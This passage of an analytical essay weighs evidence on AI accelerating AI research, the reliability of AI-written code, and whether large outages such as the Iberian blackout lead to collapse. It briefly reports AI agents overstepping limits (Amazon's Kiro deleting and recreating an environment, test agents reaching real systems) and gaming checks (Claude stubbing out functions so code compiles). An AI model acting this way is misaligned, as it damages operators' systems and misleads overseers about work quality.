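A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking if the ratings are even roughly right. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed set of tasks and finished them instantly, the whole set would get done only about 1.35 times as fast. So the rise doesn't contradict Anthropic's other statement in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

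Anthropic's position shifted as it prepared to go public. Its policy on dangerous capabilities sets a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, to roughly double the baseline pace. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, describes an amended prospectus in which the company said it might soon cross this threshold but had not found that any current model had done so. The company also admitted that it had not always recognized past accelerations promptly. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report relaying Gizmodo, dates such a warning to the November 2 version and adds that in the November 10 version the company treats the threshold as already met.

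This probably does not mean that the explosion has begun. According to Playtech, the policy applies when specialists observe or anticipate such an acceleration, so the change may reflect a new judgment about future models rather than a new discovery. A doubled pace would also not imply runaway acceleration. At r = 0.7, research could double in speed when AI took over and then slow down.

Anthropic has reasons in its prospectus both to emphasize risks and to present AI research as close to speeding itself up. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) describes the document's extensive warnings, and companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of a business plan in which the company claims it will lose to its rivals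 if it fails. Investors would therefore like to hear that the loop is nearly closed.

Anthropic considers a stall in progress unlikely because the curves have not flattened so far, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is weak evidence, because the early part of an S-curve does not flatten either.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. The models did better 50% of the time in 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This comparison deserves more attention than counts of code because skeptics expect choosing what to try next to be the part of research that people keep longest. On other tests, models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they often failed at complex debugging.

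### Evidence from outside

Evidence from outside the companies is less impressive. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied what happens to software projects when programmers adopt AI. According to a September 2026 summary from MIT Sloan, coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. We would expect this from the weak-link argument, since the extra code has to wait for people to review, test and ship it. But most software developers aren't trying to build better AI, and companies whose business depends on removing these bottlenecks may do so sooner.

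In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at how OpenAI's models performed on the company's real research tasks and interpreted the results as showing no improvement. This matters to the feedback loop because a model that scores higher on general benchmarks but is no better at research adds nothing to the loop. But this is one person's interpretation of one company's tests, and a flat stretch in a short series could be noise.

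Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave it 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, and an AI system could build its successor without doing so any faster than people would have.

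In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, published a paper on the subject. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, it reports tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The mix of authors matters because it includes both people who run AI research and two of its most prominent critics. But the projection concerns the length of projects that AI can complete, and like the index of work led by Claude, it does not establish the value of r.

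### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test would hold a laboratory's staff and chips constant and measure whether its algorithms improved at a rising percentage rate. No company will stop buying chips to run this test, so outsiders have to subtract the effect of the added resources. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the data needed to do this: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies already know most of this or could find out, but outsiders have almost no data on how much laboratories spend on AI labor.

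A randomized trial could estimate how much better AI speeds up research, which is the least certain part of the calculation. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with equal access to chips, and compare their results after several months. Judges who didn't know which model each team had used would need to score finished improvements rather than lines of code. If the models were 16 points apart on Epoch's index, the 15% threshold would mean a ninefold difference in research output, which even a small trial could distinguish from a twofold one.

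Settling the dispute over computing would require a different study design, in which some teams get more AI labor and others get more chips for experiments. A cheaper version would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help very little while doubling both would help a lot, computing is a bottleneck. Managers might guess badly, but the alternative at present is Whitfill and Wu's study, which has only 27 observations.

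Companies would have to repeat these measurements with each generation of models. The effect of AI on research was close to zero a few years ago and has risen since, so a result below the threshold this year is weak evidence about next year's result.

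## Does software become more reliable as AI improves?

Even if AI speeds up AI research, the programs it writes may not become reliable as quickly. Forecasters of collapse assume that people will come to depend on software faster than engineers can make it reliable. If so, software could become more dangerous even while improving every year. Forecasters of a singularity usually take it for granted that machines able to design better machines will also write code that works.

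### Two time horizons for one model

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI system should succeed with a chosen probability. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is about eleven times shorter. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks, and the results mostly stayed within the old margins of error.

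Both horizons come from one curve, which predicts a model's success on a task from the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits this curve after running each model about eight times on each task. If we extend the curve for Opus 4.5, its 95% horizon is about two minutes and its 99% horizon about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolated, and such curves are least trustworthy at the ends, where a few badly designed tasks can shift them a lot. Still, a model that can often do half a day's work may not be reliable enough to do a five-minute job unsupervised.

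### How small errors add up

If every step of a long task has to succeed and the errors are independent, the probability of completing the task is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, as it was for Manheim's necessary parts.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

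A system that makes errors a tenth as often can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, so a modest-looking gain in reliability can appear as a large gain in ability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. An error ruins the task only if the system fails to notice it, so a system that errs on 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and catches none.

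Compounding explains only part of the gap between the two horizons. If Opus 4.5 had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, not 27. Some short tasks must be much harder for the model than others of the same length.

Two systems can each complete 80% of their jobs and still differ in how far people can rely on them. If one always succeeds at the same 80 jobs in a hundred, its owner can give the other 20 to people. If the other fails at random one time in five, somebody has to check all its work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score this kind of consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate when a system repeats the same task. The predictable system scores 1 and the random one 0.36.

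Rabanser and colleagues also measured how well systems handle reworded instructions and failed connections, and whether the systems' stated confidence matches their results. They tested 15 models, released over two years, on two benchmarks. The later models were much more capable than the earlier ones but only slightly more reliable.

Part of that lag may come from the scoring. A model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds half the time drops from 1 to 0 on consistency, even though it has become more useful. Consistency should recover if later models master the task. But mastering a benchmark still falls far short of the standards of critical engineering. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and a benchmark with a few hundred tasks could not confirm a rate that low.

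### How much code AI writes, and how good it is

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and six months later he put the share well above 30%. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell AI, and they may not count the same things, since AI-written code can mean a suggestion that an engineer accepts while typing or a program that an agent writes alone.

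The most detailed evidence on quality comes from a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
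| Share labeled as AI-written | near 0% | about 90% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the bugs were old or new.

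A flat failure rate also means more failures when output doubles. Reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold. People who depend on a program suffer from its faults no matter how many good changes came with them.

An earlier study by He and colleagues found that open-source projects using the coding tool Cursor gained speed but suffered a lasting loss of quality. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when programmers took over code that others had written with AI. Researchers at New York University reported in 2021 that about 40% of the programs GitHub's Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks contained security flaws. Copilot was then far weaker than the tools of 2026.

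Human review is also shrinking in open-source AI projects, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Among "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though it fell only to 40% in projects that stayed active throughout.

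Automated reviewers may catch as many faults as tired people who approve changes without comment. But the same model may both write and review the code, and its review adds little protection if it overlooks the same kinds of faults it introduces.

### Did AI cause the outages?

Several outages in 2025 and 2026 led to reports that AI-written code was bringing down the Internet. Most of these claims shrink on inspection.

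In October 2025 a failure spread through Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to much of the Internet. Hall (2026) notes in *AI code quality* that the published cause was a timing fault in automated address management, which erased the address of a central database service. The defect was in ordinary automation, not AI-written code.

A smaller incident that December probably did involve AI. Citing the *Financial Times*, The Decoder reports that AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon called the interruption brief, said that it affected one cost-tracking tool in one of 39 regions, and blamed misconfigured access controls. Kiro's decision and the misconfigured controls could both have contributed, because an agent can delete only what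 its permissions allow. Amazon denied that a second outage the newspaper had reported took place. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

The dispute over AI's role in failures at Amazon's retail site is harder to settle. In March 2026 the site had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this reference was removed from the note before the meeting. Amazon acknowledges that one of the four incidents involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It says that the other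 three did not involve AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of the four. Amazon knows the facts best but also has the most reason to play them down.

Counts of AI incidents can include such disputed claims as facts. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, blames the outages on poorly reviewed AI code and includes AWS, which Amazon says was not involved. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, covers a survey which found that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code. Even if that figure is accurate, we would need to know how often human code failed at the same organizations to judge whether AI code is less reliable. Where AI writes most of the code, it can also write most of the faulty code, even if its code fails less often than human code.

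The largest wave of outages came in November 2026. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* lists Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Chase, United Airlines and Apple among those affected. It attributes the outages indirectly to AI, because AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 in one month, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Any of these fixes can break something else.

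This explanation is plausible in general but fits the two most prominent failures poorly. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, summarizes Microsoft's initial report, which traces its outage to a faulty fix from July. The fault did no harm for over three months, until a certain kind of load made servers lock up. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* describes the resulting cascade, in which the system moved work from failing servers to others, which then struggled under the extra load. Microsoft says that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, report that the final explanation for the FAA's grounding of the country's flights was newly installed fiber-optic cable.

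AI contributed to one or two modest outages, but there is no good evidence that AI-written code caused any of the largest. Those look like the failures that Perrow attributed to tight coupling long before AI wrote code. In 2026, AI agents being tested also reached real systems outside the test, a kind of unreliability that older critics of software did not foresee.

### Can AI replace old code?

Lanier argued that old code locks programmers in because changing it is too risky. A recent test of this claim is Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

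In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of code in eleven days in May 2026. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers received only the change, not the writer's reasoning.

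At first, copies of Claude interfered with one another's unsaved work. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He then changed the instructions and had the reviewers reject such workarounds.

The main reason to trust the result is Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. In an early full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 still did. Sumner merged the new code once it passed the suite on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

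Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so independent checks are useful. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found strong signs that it was running the new version of Bun. Sumner says the tool started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This evidence supports the claim that the port works in daily use, but a lack of complaints can't show how many rare faults remain.

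The port of Bun is strong evidence that AI can now replace a large program that people depend on, but weaker evidence that it can replace the old systems in banks and government offices. Bun was only about five years old, its author supervised the work, and few old systems have tests as thorough as Bun's. A payroll program from 1985 may have almost no tests, and other programs may rely on quirks that nobody wrote down. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

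### Automatic repair and proof

AI can also repair old programs without replacing them. In August 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the organizers' planted flaws, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws as well. Microsoft's 1,400 fixes in a month suggest that discovery now works on a much larger scale, but also that widely used software contained many more flaws than most people had assumed.

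Tests can reveal faults, but they can't prove that none remain. To show that, a programmer can specify mathematically what a program must do, then prove that it always does it. A small checking program verifies every step of the proof. In 2009 Australian researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, which is far too much work for most software.

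AI could greatly reduce the work of writing such proofs. Its unreliability would hardly matter, because the checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake. This is probably the best reason to think that more capable machines could produce dependable code, and it would also weaken Manheim's assumption that weak points stay hard to find.

Even when a program is mathematically proven to meet its specification, someone still has to decide what the program must do, which Brooks considered the essential difficulty of software. If the specification ignores heavy loads, the program may still lock up under one. Nor can a proof prevent physical damage to the equipment the program depends on, such as a fiber-optic cable.

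### Attackers or defenders?

A tool that finds flaws for Microsoft can also find them for criminals. At first the attacker has the easier job. A company that discovers a flaw has to write a fix, test it and persuade customers to install it, while an attacker needs only one victim who hasn't installed it. The fix can also show attackers where to look. In the longer run, defenders benefit because they can search their code before they release it and because a flaw usually stays fixed.

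Whether attackers or defenders benefit first therefore depends largely on how quickly a system's owner can update it. A company that runs a service centrally can change it overnight, so defenders should gain early there. Hospital equipment and factory controllers often run for years without an update, which should give attackers an early advantage.

Fixing flaws quickly can itself cause outages. If one fix in a thousand causes a serious outage, 170 fixes a month would cause one about every six months, and 1,400 a month would cause one about every three weeks. Longer testing would prevent some of these outages but give attackers more time to exploit the flaws. The problem should ease once AI has found most of the old flaws, unless it is adding new ones just as fast.

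### Signs that reliability is gaining

The evidence so far doesn't support either assumption in its simple form. AI can produce reliable code when good tests or proofs catch its mistakes, but much of the world's software has neither. The evidence also doesn't show that AI has made each change to a program more dangerous, but the number of changes is growing and people are checking a smaller share of them.

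Reliance on software is harder to measure than its reliability. If outages become half as frequent but each one harms three times as many people, total harm rises by half. A useful record would therefore track how many hours people lose each year to failures of services they can't do without, and how long the worst failure lasts. If both fell for several years while AI wrote more of the code, reliability would be improving faster than reliance was growing.

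Other signs could appear sooner. METR's 80% horizon would grow faster than its 50% horizon. The number of serious flaws found each month would fall even though people searched as hard as before. Engineers would use AI to replace old, poorly tested systems, and the replacements would keep working on their busiest days.

Companies could also publish who or what wrote and reviewed the change behind each serious outage. They would need to publish the same information for changes that caused no trouble. Otherwise, readers would learn how many serious outages involved AI code but not whether human code would have failed less.

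## Do large failures turn into collapse?

Large technical failures happen every year, and nearly all of them end within days, without the lasting breakdown that the forecasts of collapse describe.

### From outage to collapse

An outage would have to go through several stages to become a collapse:

1. An important system fails.
2. The failure spreads to other things people depend on, such as water, payments and communications.
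3. The outage outlasts stocks of food, fuel and clean water.
4. Repairs fail, perhaps because the crews have no spare parts, electricity or food.
5. Public order breaks down, and the institutions that organize repair and trade stop working.

Reserves of backup power, fuel and food are small. Mobile phone masts often have batteries for only a few hours, hospitals keep generator fuel for a few days, and supermarkets rely on frequent deliveries. In 2011 the German parliament's office of technology assessment studied a hypothetical blackout lasting at least two weeks across several states, and concluded that preventing a collapse of the whole society would hardly be possible.

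Keeping outages short provides most of the protection against collapse, because an outage that outlasts the stocks also wears out repair crews and police, making failed repairs and disorder more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one failure in ten gets through each of the last four stages. Only one in 10,000 would then end in collapse. If a long outage raises the chance of getting through the repair and disorder stages to 50% each, the figure becomes one in 400.

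### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. People feared that power, banking and transport would fail at midnight. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%, and the consulting firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide.

Very little went wrong. US intelligence agencies lost some satellite data for a few days. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

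Engineers who worked on the Year 2000 computer problem credit the repairs for the lack of serious failures, since their tests had revealed real errors. Skeptics such as the economist John Quiggin reply that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less, and that many small American businesses did nothing, yet few of them had serious trouble. Defenders answer that these countries relied less on old custom-built programs and benefited from corrections suppliers had already made for other customers.

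Both sides are probably partly right. The repairs prevented many errors in large old systems. But the experience of those who did little to prepare suggests that most of the remaining errors would have caused scattered outages, which people could have fixed one at a time. Engineers had years of warning, so the episode is poor evidence of how well people would recover from a surprise.

### Failures that left the equipment intact

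Later failures came without warning. The harm figures are estimates of different things, so they allow only a rough comparison of the events.

| Event | Reach | Recovery | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | 50 million people | Up to 4 days in the US, with shortages in Ontario for over a week | About 90 deaths in New York City; $4–10 billion in the US |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | About 10 days for nearly all machines | $5.4 billion for large US companies |
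| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Over 50 million people | 12 to 18 hours | About 170 deaths in Spain |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Thousands of companies | About 15 hours | Up to $581 million in insured losses |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | 74 countries and territories | About a day | $300–500 million in insured losses |

The 2003 blackout began in Ohio, where alarm software in a power company's control room stopped working because two processes had tried to change the same data at once. For more than an hour, the operators did not know their alarms had failed, while power lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The overload then spread, and more than 260 power plants stopped, most of them within minutes. Investigators blamed the company's failure to trim the trees as well as the software. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis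 and Riou, 2026) cites a study that linked the 2003 event to a 122% rise in accidental deaths and a 25% rise in other deaths.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its faulty update made the software look for a twenty-first item of data when it had only twenty, which crashed the whole computer. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. If each of the 8.5 million affected computers took 15 minutes to repair, the work would take about 2.1 million hours. 100,000 technicians working at once could finish it in about 21 hours.

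Amazon's engineers restored the missing database address within about three hours. The outage lasted about twelve more hours, largely because the system that starts new servers had a backlog it could not clear. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. The delay shows that recovering from a fault can be harder than fixing it, even when nothing is physically broken.

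The failures of autumn 2026 reached many services but ended quickly. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that a power problem at one London data center in October disrupted 38 Google Cloud services and, as a result, card payments at the bank Revolut across Europe. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that during a Microsoft outage, British police could not receive crime reports online and pharmacists warned of late prescriptions. Kommersant's *Масштабные технические сбои в мире осенью 2026 года* (2026) also describes a fault in British air traffic control that disrupted 2,145 flights and a data center failure that stopped 128 Japanese financial institutions for several hours.

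CityNews doubts that the failures had a common origin. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes them mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, not cyberattacks. A cluster of failures like this could still become dangerous if they coincided and blocked one another's repair, but these did not.

### The Iberian blackout

The Iberian blackout is unusually well documented because 49 experts investigated it for ten months. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the continent's most severe blackout in over 20 years.

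The immediate problem was excessive voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power, a flow that does no useful work but affects the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) set out the sequence:

1. Shortly after noon, operators calmed two episodes of oscillation in the grid by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This worked, but it also raised the voltage.
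2. At 12:32 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less just as the voltage was rising.
3. At 12:32:57 safety equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, which removed another 355 megawatts. Each loss of generation raised the voltage and triggered more disconnections. Within about 78 seconds, the grid had lost more than 2,500 megawatts.
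4. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Five seconds later, the last link to France shut off.

Spain had devices that could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. Some generators also disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The automatic defenses worked as designed and cut off customers, which helps when generation is short but does not fix excessive voltage. This fits Manheim's warning that engineers make systems that tolerate expected faults but remain exposed to unexpected ones.

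Poor voltage control was the main weakness behind the Iberian blackout, and existing technology can correct it. Some commentators instead blamed renewable energy itself, or a lack of the heavy spinning generators whose inertia steadies a grid. The British research center UKERC rejects both explanations in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe.

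Outside help sped up the recovery. Crews tried to restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations. Where this failed, as in Galicia and Andalusia, operators brought in power from neighboring zones. France and Morocco also supplied power for the restart. Phone links to some power stations and local grid companies failed, which slowed the work. At 22:55 Spain had 55% of its supply back, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency services. The national grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95% of demand by seven the next morning.

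Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, half of them to fires or fumes from improvised light, heat or power. Konstantinoudis and Riou compared total deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range from 28 to 300, and found no clear rise in Portugal. An earlier estimate in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) was 147, but its range included zero.

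Over the full week, the rise in deaths in Spain was no longer clear. Some of the victims may have been so frail that the blackout brought their deaths forward by only days. The weather was also mild, which may have limited the number of deaths. After a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11% over three days, compared with 2.4% in Spain.

### When the power stays off

None of these outages lasted long enough to exhaust most people's food. Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, is a much harder test. It destroyed much of the transmission network and cut power to the whole island of about 3.3 million people. Four months later, almost a third of customers still had no electricity, and the last customers waited about eleven months for it to return.

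The government first counted 64 deaths. A George Washington University study later estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, about 0.09% of the population, and a Harvard household survey suggested 4,645, with a very wide margin of error. The storm, the blackout and the loss of medical care all contributed, and these studies can't cleanly separate their effects.

Puerto Rico did not collapse in Tainter's sense. Its government kept working, schools and businesses reopened, and trade resumed. This counts heavily against the German forecast that two weeks without power would be enough to cause collapse. But Puerto Rico had a lot of outside help. Federal agencies shipped in tens of millions of meals, along with generators and fuel. Mainland utilities sent crews, and roughly 130,000 people, about 4% of the population, left within a year. The mainland had about a hundred times as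 many people as the island, so no other country could provide comparable help if the whole United States lost power. In a global failure, there would be no unaffected country to send help.

Cuba had the longest large power failure of 2026. Infobae's *El incendio en una central termoeléctrica de Cuba* (2026) reports eight national blackouts by mid-October and daily cuts of more than 20 hours in much of the country. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) had counted at least six by September, so the totals depend on what counts as a national failure. Many of the power stations date from the 1960s and 1970s, and an American oil blockade since January has worsened the fuel shortage. After a fire on October 16, nine of Cuba's sixteen large thermal generating units were out of service.

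Cubans have adapted, but with great hardship. TV Azteca's *Crisis energética en Cuba* (2026) describes food rotting in Havana after 40 hours without power, families cooking with wood on the sidewalk, and people paying to charge their phones. In Granma province, some circuits had been without power for more than 60 hours by November 12. When the whole province lost power the next day, vital facilities ran on generators, according to Infobae's *Una avería en la línea de 110 kilovoltios deja sin electricidad* (2026). Rights campaigners recorded 766 protests in the first half of the year.

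The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026) reports that the utility still expected to supply only 1,058 of the 2,780 megawatts needed at the evening peak on December 1. But the state continues to ration power and repair plants, and the country received 343,000 barrels of American fuel in September despite the blockade. Old equipment and a lack of money and fuel caused this crisis, so it doesn't confirm the argument from complex software, but it shows that repairs can keep failing for months without public order breaking down completely.

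### Could a solar storm or an attack destroy the grid?

The most serious forecasts assume that many large transformers are destroyed at once. Manufacturers build them largely to order, and a buyer may wait two years or more. Extra technicians solved the CrowdStrike failure, but they could not solve a transformer shortage, because factories can make only a limited number at a time.

A solar storm could do such damage when a cloud of charged gas from the sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance drives currents through long power lines, which can overheat transformers. In March 1989 a storm left six million people in Quebec without power for about nine hours. The Carrington event of 1859 was a much stronger solar storm.

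The best-known severe estimate, by the engineer John Kappenman, appeared in a 2008 report from the US National Academies. He calculated that a very strong geomagnetic storm could endanger more than 300 large American transformers and leave 130 million people without power. The report mentions costs of $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year and a recovery of four to ten years. In 2013 the insurance market Lloyd's put the number of Americans at risk at 20 to 40 million, with outages of 16 days to two years.

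In 2012 NERC, the American grid reliability organization, disputed the extent of the damage. It thought the voltage would probably collapse before most transformers overheated. The power would go out across a large area, but operators could turn most of the equipment back on within hours or days. This happened in Quebec and Spain, where rapid disconnection spread the blackout but also protected the machines.

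Estimates of the chance of another Carrington event range from less than 2% to about 12% per decade. In May 2024 the strongest geomagnetic storm in about twenty years caused no major blackout, but it disrupted the satellite positioning that guides modern tractors. Some farmers in the American Midwest had to stop planting, though most of them could wait until the signal returned. This was a small example of the dependence Manheim describes.

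Attackers could target the equipment that is hardest to replace. In 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a federal analysis in which the loss of nine critical substations on a hot day blacked out the whole country. According to a related memo, the grid could stay down for at least 18 months if the attackers also destroyed a transformer factory. They would have to choose their targets precisely and coordinate the attack, and the 18-month estimate assumes that utilities could not work around the damage.

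In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Operators rerouted the power and avoided a major blackout, and repairs took about a month. Russia's attacks on Ukraine have been much more severe. Since 2022, repeated strikes have destroyed or cut off more than half of Ukraine's prewar generating capacity, causing long blackouts and great hardship. The Ukrainian state has kept working, helped by spare equipment and electricity from the rest of Europe. Both cases show that operators can keep supplying power from a damaged grid, though neither rules out a simultaneous attack that overwhelms repair crews.

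### Would most Americans die?

Advocates of grid protection often warn that a long national blackout would kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. The number traces to a July 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulses, the bursts of energy that a nuclear explosion high above the Earth would produce. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a forthcoming novel in which most Americans die after such an attack, and asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on the threat, whether this was realistic.

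Graham thought the number was "in the correct range". He reasoned that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy. He also said nobody had experience of losing a country's infrastructure on this scale. The former CIA director James Woolsey and the commission's Peter Pry later repeated the figure, often without saying it began as an informal answer to a question about fiction.

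The estimate assumes that nearly all infrastructure fails, that nobody restores much of it within a year, and that survivors can eat only what a preindustrial countryside would produce. Critics dispute the first assumption most strongly. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, found that a pulse could cause a blackout across several states but probably not a national one. Supporters of the commission accused the institute of underestimating the pulse. Even if they are right, a stronger pulse alone would not justify the 90% figure.

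A recent American corn harvest contains enough calories to feed more than a billion people for a year. If a blackout began just after the harvest, the immediate problem would be getting grain to cities and making it edible, rather than growing it. Huge numbers of people might still die, because trucks need fuel and water pumps need power. But the death rate would depend on how soon some trains, trucks and pumps could run again, and Graham's comparison with a rural economy leaves this out.

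Puerto Rico's estimated death rate was about 0.09%, a thousandth of the 90% claimed for a national blackout. The island received so much help that its death rate is too optimistic a guide to a national blackout. Still, the gap is so large that anyone who defends the 90% figure should support it with a model of food, water and repair, not only an analogy with the past.

### Growing food without industry

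Researchers have produced better estimates for farming. In a 2024 paper, Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues modeled a worldwide loss of the industries that supply farmers. They estimated how much corn, rice, soy and wheat the world's farmers could grow without normal supplies, based on how current yields vary with the use of fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery.

Average yields fell by 15% to 37% in the first year, when farmers could ration their remaining stocks, and by 35% to 48% once the stocks ran out. Industrial farming regions in Europe and the Americas had large losses, up to 95% in some places, while much of Africa lost little because its farmers already used few of these supplies.

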